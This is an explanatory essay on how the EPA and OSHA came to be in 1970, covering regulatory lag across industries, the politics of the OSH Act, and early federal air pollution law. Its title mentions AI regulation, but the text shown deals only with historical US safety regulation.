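# Why US safety regulators such as the EPA and OSHA took decades to emerge, and what that suggests for regulating AI

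## What do the EPA and OSHA do, and how long did they take to arrive?

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) are US federal safety regulators, meaning public agencies with the legal power to set and enforce safety rules for an industry. The EPA regulates pollution, and OSHA regulates safety and health at work. Both date from 1970.

People knew about many of the harms long before 1970. MacLaury, the Labor Department's historian, notes in *The Job Safety Law of 1970* that Massachusetts officials were urging a law against unventilated workplaces in 1870, a century before OSHA was created. Regulators arrived much sooner for other dangers, and the length of any such delay depends a good deal on which events are chosen as its start and end.

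### What OSHA does

President Richard Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act on December 29, 1970, and OSHA opened inside the Department of Labor in April 1971. Its powers and limits come from that one statute. According to OSHA's 30th-anniversary history (OSHA, 2001), the act also set up a research institute alongside the agency to study hazards and an independent commission to hear employers who contest a penalty.

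The *OSH Act of 1970* (OSHA, 1970) requires every employer it covers to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and to obey OSHA's standards. These standards are specific requirements, such as a guard on a machine or a limit on the amount of a chemical in the air. The first requirement, usually called the general duty clause, lets inspectors act on a danger that no standard covers. Inspectors arrive without warning, and the act penalizes anyone who tips off the employer. But inspectors cannot shut a plant on their own authority. According to MacLaury, congressional negotiators dropped a clause that would have let the Secretary of Labor close a plant in cases of imminent danger, so the department has to ask a federal judge to do it.

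OSHA covers most private employers in all 50 states. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that it does so directly or through state programs, which must be at least as effective as the federal one. The act does not cover the self-employed, family members working on a family farm, or workers whose hazards another federal agency regulates, such as miners. State and local government employees are protected only where their state runs an approved program. The Department of Labor says OSHA inspects federal agencies but does not fine them.

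OSHA has few inspectors for the number of workplaces it covers. Its *Commonly Used Statistics* lists about 1,850 federal and state inspectors for 130 million workers, or one for every 70,000. Federal inspectors made 34,696 inspections in fiscal 2024, while the country has more than 8 million worksites. Congress can also restrict inspections through the annual budget. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that the Labor Department's inspector general warned in September about nearly 500 inspections of small employers in low-risk industries, which a spending rider may have barred. OSHA reviewed 27 of the files, found four that met none of the permitted exceptions, and attributed the other 23 to coding errors. The inspector general had earlier found that an average of 59% of establishments failed to submit required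 injury reports between 2016 and 2020, and that OSHA could not tell which establishments had to report.

### What the EPA does

President Nixon created the EPA through a reorganization plan rather than a statute. The plan, which he sent to Congress in July 1970, moved existing offices out of several departments and into a new agency. Under the law of the time, such a plan took effect unless either house voted it down. The EPA dates its founding to December 2, 1970, because the Senate confirmed William Ruckelshaus as its first administrator that day. *The Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), an EPA press release for the agency's 20th anniversary, lists 15 existing programs that came from five agencies, with 5,800 employees and a budget of $1.4 billion.

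The EPA took over responsibility for water pollution from the Department of the Interior, air pollution and solid waste from Health, Education and Welfare, and pesticide registration from Agriculture. In his message accompanying the plan (EPA, *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970*, 1970), Nixon argued that pollution moves between air, water and land, so scrubbing smoke may only produce sludge that pollutes a river. He wanted an independent agency because every existing department had its own mission, such as farming or resource development, that affected its view of the environment. But the plan gave the EPA no power over polluters beyond what existing statutes allowed, and Nixon conceded that it might need more legislation.

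OSHA regulates employers, while the EPA regulates pollutants, whether they come from a power station, a city sewage works or a pesticide maker. Roughly, OSHA covers hazards inside the workplace and the EPA covers those outside it. The plan did not transfer occupational health to the EPA, and the radiation limits it did transfer applied only outside the boundaries of nuclear sites.

The EPA has since become a heavy regulator. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored federal agencies on five measures, including the number of restrictions in their rules and their fines against the largest listed companies. The EPA came first, with nearly twice the score of the second-placed Federal Reserve. Counting restrictive words is a crude way to measure power, and the ranking was only meant to help researchers choose case studies, but the method alone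 probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

### The tools a society can use

A country can try to make a dangerous activity safer without a regulator by relying on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, which courts decide case by case. Nobody has to forecast what will go wrong, but liability applies only after someone is hurt, and the victim has to show who caused the injury. That is hard when a cancer appears twenty years after the exposure. From 1911 the states moved most workplace injuries out of the courts and into workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that employers pay for. Reformers hoped the cost would push employers to prevent accidents. MacLaury judges that it did little to prevent them, because premiums were so low that employers saved almost nothing by making a factory safer. The 1970 act did not change workers' compensation or liability law.

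A legislature can also set rules before anyone is hurt. In the United States, the states usually acted before the federal government. By 1890, 13 states required guards on machines and nine provided for factory inspectors. A strict state risks losing factories to a laxer one. EPA's *The Guardian*, a history of the agency's first years, mentions a governor of Indiana who feared this when Ruckelshaus, then working for the state, went after companies that were polluting its rivers. Federal law removes this reason to move within the country because it applies in every state. It may also displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. When the Labor Department issued safety rules for federal contractors in 1960, for instance, it barred the states from applying their own standards to those firms. The 1970 act, by contrast, lets a state keep its own program if the program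 is good enough.

State and federal governments can regulate safety by setting standards for firms and inspecting whether they comply. Early state laws often set standards but provided for little inspection, and some inspectors had no legal right to enter a factory. Congress has occasionally used a tax instead. In 1912, it taxed matches made with poisonous white phosphorus so heavily that nobody could sell them at a profit.

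Premarket approval is stricter than any of these. It bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. New medicines need this approval, and so do pesticides, which the EPA must register. OSHA has no similar rule for ordinary workplaces, so an employer can bring in a new machine without asking the agency first.

### Who has to prove what

Behind the choice of tool is the question of who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a few studies suggest that a solvent causes leukemia, but none is conclusive. If the government must prove the solvent dangerous, factories can keep using it while research continues. If the maker must prove it safe, it stays off the market during that time. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the burden of proof determines whether workers breathe the solvent in the meantime.

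Benzene is a real solvent of this type. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's benzene standard and established that the agency's standards must address "significant risks" to workers. OSHA therefore has to show that a risk is significant before it can regulate. Once a standard is in force, the burden of proof falls on any employer who wants an exemption. The employer must demonstrate, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that its own methods are as safe as the ones OSHA requires.

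### How long did it take?

Regulatory lag is the time between the first good documentation of a harm and an enforceable law against it. The table gives the lag for seven American cases. Each lag starts with an official report or a disaster that left a clear public record, and ends when a federal body gains the power to set national safety rules for the activity and to act against firms that break them.

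| Activity | First well-documented harm | Early state or weak federal law | First federal body with enforcement power | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1824, boiler explosion on the *Aetna*, New York | 1838, federal inspection act | 1852, federal steamboat inspectors | 28 |
| Factories | 1870, Massachusetts labor bureau report | 1877, Massachusetts inspection law | 1970, OSHA | 100 |
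| Coal mines | 1869, Avondale mine fire, Pennsylvania | 1870, Pennsylvania inspection law; 1910, federal Bureau of Mines | 1969, Interior Department, under the coal mine act | 100 |
| Drugs | 1848, House report on adulterated imports | 1848, customs checks; 1906, Pure Food and Drug Act | 1938, Food and Drug Administration | 90 |
| Air pollution | 1948, Donora smog, Pennsylvania | 1955, federal research law | 1970, EPA | 22 |
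| Aviation | 1908, first death in an airplane crash | 1911, Connecticut licensing law | 1926, Commerce Department | 18 |
| Nuclear power | 1961, fatal reactor accident, Idaho | 1946, law keeping reactors in government hands | 1954, Atomic Energy Commission | −7 |

The median lag is 28 years, but the lags vary widely. Three are 90 years or more, three are between 18 and 28, and in nuclear power the regulator came before the first reactor deaths. These seven cases, picked because they are well known, cannot settle whether governments got quicker with practice. Aviation and nuclear power, the youngest industries here, were regulated relatively quickly, which might suggest that they did. But the lag for steamboats, the oldest industry, was less than a third of the lag for coal mines.

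Several of the dates are also debatable. Chicago and Cincinnati passed ordinances against smoke in 1881, and if those count as proof of a known harm, the lag for air pollution is 89 years instead of 22. The lag for factories depends on which law counts as the end date. Massachusetts passed a factory law seven years after its labor bureau asked for one. A federal law of 1936 let the Labor Department ban hazardous conditions on government contracts, and if a rule for contractors is enough, the lag is 66 years. The nuclear industry had a negative lag for its reactors but a lag of 20 years for its uranium miners. MacLaury reports that the Atomic Energy Commission found dangerous radiation in uranium mines in 1947, and the Labor Department did not impose a limit until 1967.

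The delay is shortest when counted from the disaster just before a law. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 coal miners in November 1968, and the coal mine act followed 13 months later.

Congress passed some safety laws within three years of a disaster or a federal study. A poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about a hundred people in the fall of 1937, and Congress passed a new drug law the next June. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, and Congress passed the act creating today's Federal Aviation Administration in August 1958. No single disaster preceded the law on white phosphorus matches, but a federal study described match workers' rotting jaws in 1910, and Congress taxed the matches in 1912. Physicians in Vienna, however, had described the same disease in 1845.

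The coal mine act of 1969 thus took either one year or a hundred, depending on where the count starts. The short figure measures only how fast Congress moved once it was paying attention, and it leaves out the many earlier mining disasters that produced no enforceable law. Hindsight can distort the long figure by making an early report look more conclusive than it did to its first readers, but that figure is still the better guide to how long workers and neighbors lived with a documented danger. From here on, regulatory lag therefore means the years from the first good documentation of a harm to the first federal law enforceable against it nationwide, and any interval counted from a disaster is labeled as such. OSHA's regulatory lag was a century, and the EPA's was 22 years for air pollution.

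## Why did OSHA arrive only in 1970?

States regulated workplaces in the century before OSHA, but mostly with little enforcement. From 1911, workers' compensation eased some of the pressure on employers. Until the 1960s, the federal government largely limited itself to research, advice and regulating its own contractors. A federal workplace safety law then went from a marginal idea to a signed act in about four years.

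### State laws and the injured worker

The Massachusetts law of 1877 required guards on belts, shafts and gears, protection on elevators and adequate fire exits. Labor groups had pushed for it, and other states followed. The Department of Labor's *Government Regulation of Workers' Safety and Health, 1877-1917* credits the resulting inspection systems with significant improvements. But the laws named particular hazards, so reformers had to return to each state's legislature whenever a new machine or chemical appeared. The Department of Labor's *Critique of State Action* quotes J. Lynn Barnard's complaint of "forty five battles to fight instead of one."

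An injured worker could also sue, but usually had little hope of winning. If a railroad brakeman was crushed between two cars, the company could argue that he knew the job was dangerous when he took it, that a fellow employee had given the wrong signal, or that he had been careless himself. Any of these defenses could defeat the claim, and co-workers who testified for him risked losing their jobs. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys from around 1900 in which only about half of fatal accidents led to any payment. The average payment was about half a year's wages.

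Crystal Eastman investigated work accidents for the Pittsburgh Survey, a study of living and working conditions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in 1907 and 1908. In more than half of her cases, the employer bore none of the family's lost income. The Pittsburgh Survey concluded that employers should pay a substantial part, both because it was fair and because the expense would encourage them to remove the causes of accidents. Until then, MacLaury writes, Americans had treated compensation mainly as a humanitarian measure.

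In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in New York City killed 146 workers, most of them young immigrant women. Locked doors contributed to the toll. *What Happened to International Labour Standards and Human Rights at Work?* recounts that New York adopted factory legislation soon afterwards. No federal factory law followed, but workers' compensation did spread across the country in those years.

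### Why compensation prevented so little

Workers' compensation paid injured employees a fixed amount regardless of fault, and in return they normally gave up the right to sue. Courts struck down the earliest state laws, and Wisconsin's 1911 law was the first to stay in force. By 1921 most states had such a law.

Many employers wanted workers' compensation. Juries had begun to make larger awards, some legislatures were weakening the old defenses, and a fixed payment was easier to plan for than a lawsuit. Unions were slower to agree because they preferred to abolish the defenses and keep the right to sue, and they saw compensation as a way of dealing with injuries after they happened. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, reports in *A Short History of Private and Public Activities* (1985) that the promise of an incentive for employers to prevent injuries helped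 win the unions over.

Insurance premiums were supposed to give firms an incentive to improve safety, because a firm with few accidents would pay less. MacLaury thought the premiums were too low to prevent many accidents. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a factory with a payroll of $500,000 pays 1% of it in premiums, and a good record cuts that by a tenth. The factory saves $500 a year, which will not pay for rebuilding a production line. Small firms had even less incentive, because according to Aldrich they paid essentially the same premium whatever their record.

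Workers' compensation mostly excluded occupational disease. Only 10 states covered it in 1928, and seven did not begin until after 1950. In states without coverage, an employer whose dust or solvents slowly made workers ill paid no higher premium for it.

Aldrich nevertheless gives compensation more credit than MacLaury does. He argues that once accidents became expensive, large companies set up safety departments and put guards on their machines, and the long decline in injuries began. In steel, the injury rate fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39. Some of that decline had other causes. U.S. Steel had formed its safety committee in 1908, before any state compensation law took hold, and factories later became safer as they electrified and kept their workers longer. The two accounts are compatible if large firms responded to the higher cost of accidents but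 hardly any firms responded to the premium discount.

Compensation also turned disputes over dangerous work into disputes among doctors, lawyers and officials over who was eligible and how much they should receive, according to *Before OSHA*, a chapter of the political scientist Charles Noble's history of the agency. This change may have suited employers as much as the predictable cost did.

Wisconsin's second innovation, which mattered more for OSHA, was a permanent industrial commission that could write detailed safety rules after hearing from labor and management, so a new hazard no longer required a new statute. The economist John R. Commons had found the idea in Europe, and federal regulators eventually adopted it.

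### Federal advice and federal contracts

Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's labor secretary, created the Bureau of Labor Standards in 1934. It was the first permanent federal agency whose main purpose was the safety and health of the whole workforce, but its job was to help states improve their own laws. The Walsh-Healey Act of 1936, which covered working conditions on government contracts, went further but still relied on the states. A contractor that obeyed its state's safety laws was presumed to have complied with the federal act, according to the statute as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Specialized Industries*.

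In December 1960 the department turned mostly informal guidelines into mandatory rules for contractors. It held no hearings first, which annoyed unions as well as employers. The National Safety Council, a business-dominated body that promoted voluntary programs, called the result a "monumental set of rigid regulations." The department proposed revisions in 1963 and held two weeks of hearings the following March. More than 100 witnesses appeared, mostly from industry. They argued that the rules were illegal and technically poor, and that they undermined both the state programs and the voluntary efforts of business.

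Neither private standards nor state regulation was working well. The main private body writing safety standards, now called the American National Standards Institute, allowed 160 trade associations but only six unions to take part in its committees in the late 1960s. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1968 survey in which most states had more game wardens than safety inspectors. State spending on job safety ranged from 1 cent per worker in Wyoming to $2.70 in Oregon. When Pennsylvania banned beta-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, a plant in another state soon began making it.

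### The uranium miners

The campaign for a general federal law began with an attempt to save a small office. In 1965 the Public Health Service proposed to abolish its occupational health division. George Taylor, an economist at the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, worked with sympathetic government doctors to prevent this. According to Noble's *Liberalism at Work* (1986), they obtained a task force, which recommended giving the division major regulatory powers and $50 million a year instead of abolishing it. In its report, the task force warned that a new chemical entered the workplace every 20 minutes and that evidence strongly linked cancer to work.

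The Surgeon General rejected the recommendations, but the AFL-CIO endorsed them. In May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson told labor reporters it was time to act on the effects of work on health. Two departments then fought over the program. Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) wanted to do research and enforce health standards for federal contractors. The Labor Department wanted to regulate all workplaces and run the program itself. By the end of 1966 their joint task force was deadlocked.

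MacLaury (1998), in *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines*, argues that a newspaper story ended the deadlock. On March 9, 1967, Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz read in the Washington Post about John Morrill, a uranium miner dying of lung cancer. Uranium miners inhaled the radioactive products of radon gas, and almost a hundred had died of lung cancer since the 1940s. The Public Health Service had reported in 1960 that veteran miners developed the disease at five times the expected rate.

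Several agencies knew about the danger, and each had a reason to leave it to another. The Atomic Energy Commission, which bought the uranium, regulated radiation only outside the mines. The Bureau of Mines had no authority to inspect uranium mines on its own until 1966. The Labor Department had authority because nearly every mine worked under a government contract, but it had deferred to the other two. Wirtz learned of this authority only after the Post's reporter, John Reistrup, called to ask about it.

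The Federal Radiation Council, an interagency body, met on May 4 to choose a yearly limit on the radiation miners breathe in, measured in "working level months." Its staff had proposed 12, mining companies considered 36 more feasible, and unions wanted 4. The council split three to three on the Labor Department's proposal, which would have reached 4 after an 18-month transition, and again on a compromise from the Atomic Energy Commission.

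Wirtz had expected this and had a limit of 3.6 ready, which he announced the next day under the Walsh-Healey Act. At congressional hearings, critics objected that the evidence was too weak and the limit impossible to meet. Wirtz later acknowledged weaknesses in his data but thought the case for any other number was no more conclusive. Ventilation, he said, "doesn't belong on the same balance sheet with cancer." The final rule came in June, but the government later relaxed the limit to 4 and postponed it until July 1971.

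The affair led Wirtz to advocate a general law. In October 1967 Joseph Califano, Johnson's domestic policy adviser, asked the Bureau of the Budget for a bill. According to MacLaury, the bureau accepted the Labor Department's entire plan. Noble writes instead that budget officials designed the program largely by themselves, shutting out the heads of both departments, and gave it to Labor partly because the unions preferred that. Noble also writes that Califano had been looking since 1966 for "quality-of-life" issues that Johnson could use in the 1968 election, and that job safety came up under accident prevention.

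Noble's version fits better with Wirtz's later admission that he learned only days in advance how prominent the bill would be in Johnson's program. The uranium scandal gave the Labor Department a vivid example of what happens when several agencies share a duty, and it probably helped the department win the contest with HEW. But the White House was looking for a bill of this kind before Wirtz read about the scandal in the newspaper.

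### From Johnson's bill to Nixon's signature

Johnson sent his proposal to Congress in January 1968. Wirtz told the committees that work was injuring more Americans than the war in Vietnam, and he showed photographs of gruesome accidents. The department then published similar pictures in a booklet called *On the Job Slaughter*. Industry found that many of the booklet's pictures were 20 to 30 years old and accused the department of deception.

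The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, led the opposition. It denied that there was much of a problem and accused the unions of trying to create a labor "czar." Its magazine warned that former welfare recipients would return as inspectors to take revenge on American capitalism. But some large companies, including Kodak, Du Pont and General Electric, had accepted federal regulation in principle during private talks, provided that the Labor Department did not run it. The talks failed over that condition. Johnson announced in March that he would not seek re-election, and the bill never reached a floor vote in either house.

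Richard Nixon had promised a safety law in a campaign speech in Cincinnati, and his aides found the promise when they went through his speeches after the election. His bill of August 1969 gave a five-member board the power to set standards. The Chamber changed sides and supported the bill because business preferred a board to the Labor Department, the administration had consulted industry while drafting it, and many employers had concluded that some law was inevitable. The unions opposed it because the board, rather than the Labor Department, would set standards.

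| | Johnson's bill, 1968 | Nixon's bill, 1969 | Act of 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | Secretary of Labor | Five-member board | Secretary of Labor |
| Who inspects | Labor Department | Labor Department | Labor Department |
| Duty beyond the written standards | Provide safe and healthful work | None | Remove recognized serious hazards |
| Penalties | Fines, jail, loss of federal contracts | Only for willful, flagrant violations | Fines for ordinary violations; jail if a willful violation kills a worker |
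| Workers' role in enforcement | None specified | Added in later versions | May join inspections and contest some decisions |

The administration offered two further versions to win over moderate Democrats and some union officials, and it nearly succeeded. The AFL-CIO's chief lobbyist, Andrew Biemiller, thought a stronger bill would lose on the House floor and recommended one of the compromises. Noble reports that only the opposition of John Sheehan, the Steelworkers' lobbyist, kept committee Democrats from agreeing to a compromise. The Steelworkers' president, I. W. Abel, had a personal reason to hold out, because a little-known staff lawyer had recently won more than 40% of the vote against him and he needed something to show his members.

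Congress took up the bills after the elections of November 1970. In the Senate, Nixon's version came two votes short of replacing the Democratic one. The Senate then accepted a proposal from Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, to have the Secretary of Labor set the standards and an independent commission hear employers' appeals. The House, more conservative on this issue, passed an administration-backed substitute from William Steiger of Wisconsin. But the Democratic committee chairmen had chosen liberal members to negotiate a final bill with the other house, and these negotiators adopted the Senate version almost unchanged. House Republicans planned to fight it, but gave up once the administration announced that Nixon approved of it.

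The unions got the Labor Department as regulator and defeated a proposal from the steel and chemical industries that standards be economically feasible. Javits did add the word "feasible" to the act's section on toxic substances, but he left it vague enough for lawyers to dispute later. In exchange, the unions gave up a clause guaranteeing pay to workers who walked off a hazardous job and the labor secretary's power to close a plant.

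Employers did not get the board, but they did get the review commission. They also hoped that states that kept their own programs would treat them leniently. A steel lobbyist later recalled that everyone knew the state commissions "were in bed with industry." The research institute came from another Javits amendment. *NIOSH* (Howard, 2020) explains that research was kept separate from the regulator so that the findings would be objective.

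The Chamber called the act "a substantial victory" for those in industry who wanted a fair law, which is hard to reconcile with the position it took in 1968. Nixon signed the act and took credit for it. He could not easily have vetoed a law popular with the blue-collar voters he was courting.

### Donnelly's test of four explanations

*The OSH Act*, an anniversary history by the research institute NIOSH, calls the law a response to workplace tragedies. Others have credited public concern, the environmental movement or the unions. In *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* (1982), the sociologist Patrick Donnelly checked these four explanations against data from the years before the bill and rejected them all.

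Worsening harm does not explain why the law came in 1970, because work had been getting safer. Annual deaths rose from 13,800 in 1960 to 14,200 in 1967, but employment rose faster, so deaths fell from 21 to 19 per 100,000 workers. Disabling injuries fell from 3,028 to 2,945 per 100,000. The 1920s brought no such law, even though accidents killed an estimated 20,000 workers a year.

These figures cover the whole workforce, however, and many of the new jobs were in offices and shops. Aldrich reports that the injury rate in manufacturing rose 27% between 1960 and 1970, from 12.0 to 15.2 per million hours. Factory workers could therefore have noticed their work becoming more dangerous while the national average improved. But the manufacturing rate had been higher in 1945, at 18.6, so the level of danger alone cannot explain why Congress acted when it did. Part of the explanation might be that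 the rate rose after fifteen years of improvement.

Donnelly then counted articles and found that the New York Times ran only seven on worker safety in 1967, when officials drafted the bill, against 53 in 1950. The 128 magazines he searched ran six that year. Times coverage jumped to 53 articles in 1968, after the bill existed. Gallup's polls never found enough concern about workplace conditions during the 1960s to report it. This is good evidence against a groundswell of public opinion, but weaker evidence that the press did not matter, because the uranium series appeared in the Washington Post, which Donnelly did not count. A story can also change policy without moving a national poll if the Secretary of Labor reads it.

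Donnelly found that environmentalists and workers had often been at odds over jobs, and that most links between their movements came after 1970. This seems right about the origin of the bill but understates environmentalists' later role. Environmental groups belonged to a coalition of more than a hundred organizations that lobbied for the law from 1968. Their support also helped the unions answer the charge that the bill served only union interests.

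Donnelly makes a detailed case that union leaders neglected worker safety. In 1963–64, only 21 of 450 major labor contracts provided for any cooperation between union and management on safety. The AFL-CIO's 24-page platform for 1964 gave worker safety 11 sentences, starting on page 22. The 1968 platform gave it 13, though Johnson's bill was already before Congress by then. *A Short History of Occupational Safety and Health in the United States* (Rosner and Markowitz 2020) instead credits unions with helping to mobilize hundreds of thousands of workers behind federal legislation in the 1960s. Both accounts can be true of different years. Most leaders showed little interest while officials were writing the bill, but the Steelworkers brought busloads of members to Washington once there was something to lobby for.

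### Wildcat strikes and votes

Donnelly's own explanation starts with union members rather than their leaders. In the mid-1960s many workers walked out over dangerous conditions, often in wildcat strikes, which their unions had not authorized. In 1965 more than 17,000 miners in three states struck after an employer fired five men in Moundsville, West Virginia, for refusing work they considered unsafe. That June, 12,000 Teamsters stopped deliveries around Philadelphia over a similar firing and ignored a court order and their union president, Jimmy Hoffa. In February 1967 a dispute that began partly with safety complaints at a General Motors plant in Mansfield, Ohio, took 133,000 workers off the job.

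Politicians needed these workers' votes. From late 1966, polls showed Johnson losing to any leading Republican. The chairman of the Democratic National Committee warned in August 1967 that workers were no longer following their unions' endorsements. A safety bill was a way to appeal to union members directly, and the Labor Department was drafting one that summer. In Donnelly's view, Nixon had the same motive when he answered the Democrats with a weaker bill in 1969.

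The electoral half of this argument is better supported. Noble reaches the same conclusion independently, citing Johnson's search for campaign issues and Nixon's "blue-collar strategy." Donnelly's own data weaken the half about strikes. To show that union leaders neglected safety, he points out that it never accounted for more than 1.6% of strikes in any year of the decade. But the same figure suggests that few walkouts were mainly about safety, even if some were very large. He also cites no memo or witness connecting a particular strike to the decision to write a bill.

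Noble agrees that discontent on the shop floor mattered, but notes that most wildcat strikes left no organization behind. He credits a few people, chiefly Taylor, Sheehan and Anthony Mazzocchi of the oil and chemical workers' union, with turning that discontent into a demand for federal law. Abel's near-defeat shows how members could put pressure on Congress through a union leader who wanted to keep his job. Coal miners applied pressure more directly in 1969, when 43,000 of them shut down West Virginia's mines for three weeks over black lung disease. That year's coal mine act gave the broader bill momentum.

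Workers were also discontented during the Depression, when union drives raised health and safety issues and a Democratic president depended on labor's votes, but that period produced only Perkins's advisory bureau and a law for contractors. By 1968, the failures of the state programs were well documented, and Congress had recently passed national laws on air pollution, water pollution and car safety. The Vietnam War was also straining the budget, and Johnson wanted reforms that cost the Treasury little. A safety law required only a modest agency, because employers would pay for most of the changes.

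## How did pollution control lead to the EPA?

Like workplace safety law, federal pollution law began with research and advice. Congress passed four air pollution acts between 1955 and 1967, but only the 1965 act set up enforceable national limits for new cars, and the others set up no enforceable national limits at all. In 1970 President Nixon assembled the EPA from existing offices, and Congress then gave it binding powers over air pollution nationwide.

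### Smoke ordinances and nuisance suits

For decades, cities and courts handled pollution. Chicago's 1881 ordinance made dense smoke a nuisance punishable by a fine, and many other cities followed. In 1940, St. Louis went further and required people who burned cheap soft coal to install a mechanical stoker or buy cleaner fuel. But a city could not regulate a smelter outside its limits, and cutting visible smoke did not necessarily cut sulfur dioxide, an invisible irritant gas from burning coal and smelting ore.

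The neighbors of a dirty factory could also sue for nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with the use of their land. They had to prove which factory had harmed them, and judges then weighed the harm against the value of the business. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant near Albany was a nuisance but let it keep running if the company paid for the damage. The plant had cost $45 million, and the damage came to $185,000. *Origins of the Clean Air Act* (Ahlers, 2015) cites the case as a classic example of judges' reluctance to shut down a factory. As with workers' compensation, paying for the harm could cost a company much less than preventing it.

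### Donora, 1948

Donora, Pennsylvania, lies on the Monongahela River south of Pittsburgh. About 14,000 people lived there and in Webster, across the river, and most wage earners worked at a steel and wire plant or a zinc works. On October 27, 1948, a layer of warm air settled over the valley and trapped the smoke beneath it. The town held its Halloween parade on Friday evening. The first victim died at 2 a.m. on Saturday. A high school football game went ahead that afternoon, and by 11:30 that night 17 people were dead. Two more died on Sunday, when rain cleared the air, and the twentieth victim died on November 8.

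The Public Health Service sent a team of 25, who spent five months in the field, visited a third of the houses and took more than 4,000 air samples. *Air Pollution in Donora, Pa* (Schrenk, Heimann and colleagues, 1949) reported that the smog had made 5,910 people ill (43% of the population), 1,440 of them severely. Residents had known about the deaths but had little idea how many of their neighbors were sick. The dead were between 52 and 84 years old, and most already had heart or lung disease. Smog may have killed people in the town before. Death certificates showed that almost twice as many people had died in Donora in April 1945 as in a normal month, but nobody had connected those deaths with the air.

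Oscar Ewing, who headed the Public Health Service's parent agency, admitted in a signed statement at the front of the report that officials had seen smoke as "a nuisance and annoyance rather than a serious hazard to health." The investigation changed that view. The team concluded that several pollutants had probably acted together, most likely including sulfur dioxide and fine particles. They had measured the air only after the smog lifted, so they could not know how concentrated the pollutants had been while people were dying.

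This allowed the zinc works to deny responsibility. It had closed on the Sunday on orders from its parent company, U.S. Steel, but Smithsonian Magazine's *A Darkness in Donora* reports that the plant's superintendent insisted it had used the same procedures safely since 1915. Sangaline's *'We'd Like to Forget, the World won't let Us'* recounts that when residents sued, the company called the smog an act of God.

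Surgeon General Leonard Scheele said, with good reason, that the government "must first do research." Existing limits on factory air assumed a healthy adult working an eight-hour day, whereas a town's air also has to be safe for infants and sick people who breathe it around the clock. Yet nine of the ten recommendations by Schrenk and colleagues were to reduce particular emissions, and they named the furnaces and stacks responsible for most of them. Investigators therefore knew in 1949 roughly what Donora's plants ought to cut, but no federal official had the legal power to order it.

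### Four laws before 1970

Congress did not pass an air pollution law until seven years after Donora. By then, a December 1952 fog in London had killed at least 3,000 people, and smog in Los Angeles had become national news. The table shows what the federal government could do under each act.

| Act | Factories and power plants | New cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Pay for research and advise states that ask | Research only |
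| 1963 | Call a conference, then a hearing, and eventually sue | Meet with manufacturers and report to Congress |
| 1965 | Also call conferences on expected pollution, with advisory results | Set national emission limits and seek fines |
| 1967 | Review the states' air quality standards, set them if a state fails to, and seek injunctions in emergencies | As in 1965, with every state except California barred from setting its own limits |
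| 1970 | Set national air quality standards, approve state plans to meet them, and limit emissions from new plants | Enforce cuts of 90% by fixed dates |

Research came first, according to Ahlers, because legislators thought they understood too little about the causes of air pollution to regulate it, and because they believed that controlling it was the states' job. The Senate committee behind the 1955 act promised that the act involved no federal "police power," the general authority to regulate for health and safety, which belongs to the states. Congress had to rely on its power over interstate commerce, so the act mentioned damage to crops, property and transportation as well as danger to health. It authorized $5 million a year.

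Industry was a third obstacle. At Senate hearings in 1963, a spokesman for the chemical manufacturers argued that the federal government should stay out of disputes over pollution drifting between states unless one of them asked for help. Companies also said that local efforts were enough. But the chairman, Edmund Muskie of Maine, noticed that the cities and states with the strongest controls were the ones asking for a federal law, according to Bunk's *Why History Supports the EPA's 'Good Neighbor' Rules*.

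The Clean Air Act of 1963, the first law of that name, let the federal government sue over air pollution, but only after a long procedure. The Secretary of HEW, the federal health department, first held a conference of the state and local agencies involved. If they made too little progress, he recommended remedies and waited at least six months. He then held a public hearing and waited at least six more months before he could ask the Attorney General to sue. The judge had to consider whether a cleanup was practical and affordable. If the pollution stayed inside one state, the governor also had to request the suit.

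The only reported case to come out of these conferences concerned the smell from Bishop Processing, a Maryland plant that turned chicken waste into bone meal and oils. The smell crossed the state line into Selbyville, Delaware, and the two states had tried since 1959 to stop it. Delaware asked for federal help in 1965, and HEW held a conference that November, which the company did not formally attend. The hearing followed in May 1967 and the lawsuit in March 1968. In November 1968 the company settled, agreeing to close if Delaware could show that the smell continued. Delaware did so, a judge ordered the plant to shut, and the company's last appeal failed in May 1970.

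Legal historians have usually treated this case as proof that the 1963 procedure was hopeless. Ahlers objects that the government won every reported decision and finished the whole case in less than five years. That is a fair point about the courts, but the case involved one chicken-rendering plant with an obvious smell and no other source nearby, whereas Donora had two large works and thousands of household coal fires. The rendering plant also kept operating until 1981, despite the order.

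Water pollution law developed similarly but slightly earlier. A federal program began giving states technical help in 1948 and later added grants for building sewage works. Congress copied the 1963 air conferences from the water program and borrowed from it again in 1967. Chuck Elkins, a budget examiner who handled these programs then, recalls in the EPA Alumni Association's *Behind the Scenes at the Creation of EPA* that federal control covered only waters shared between states, and that even there enforcement seemed to be mostly discussion.

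Cars were the exception. California had ordered exhaust controls for the 1966 model year, so Congress could see that the equipment existed. A few companies made nearly all cars, and cars crossed state lines every day. The Johnson administration at first called Muskie's car bill premature but accepted it once it gave HEW discretion over standards and deadlines, according to EBSCO's research guide. The House passed the bill in September 1965 by 294 to 4.

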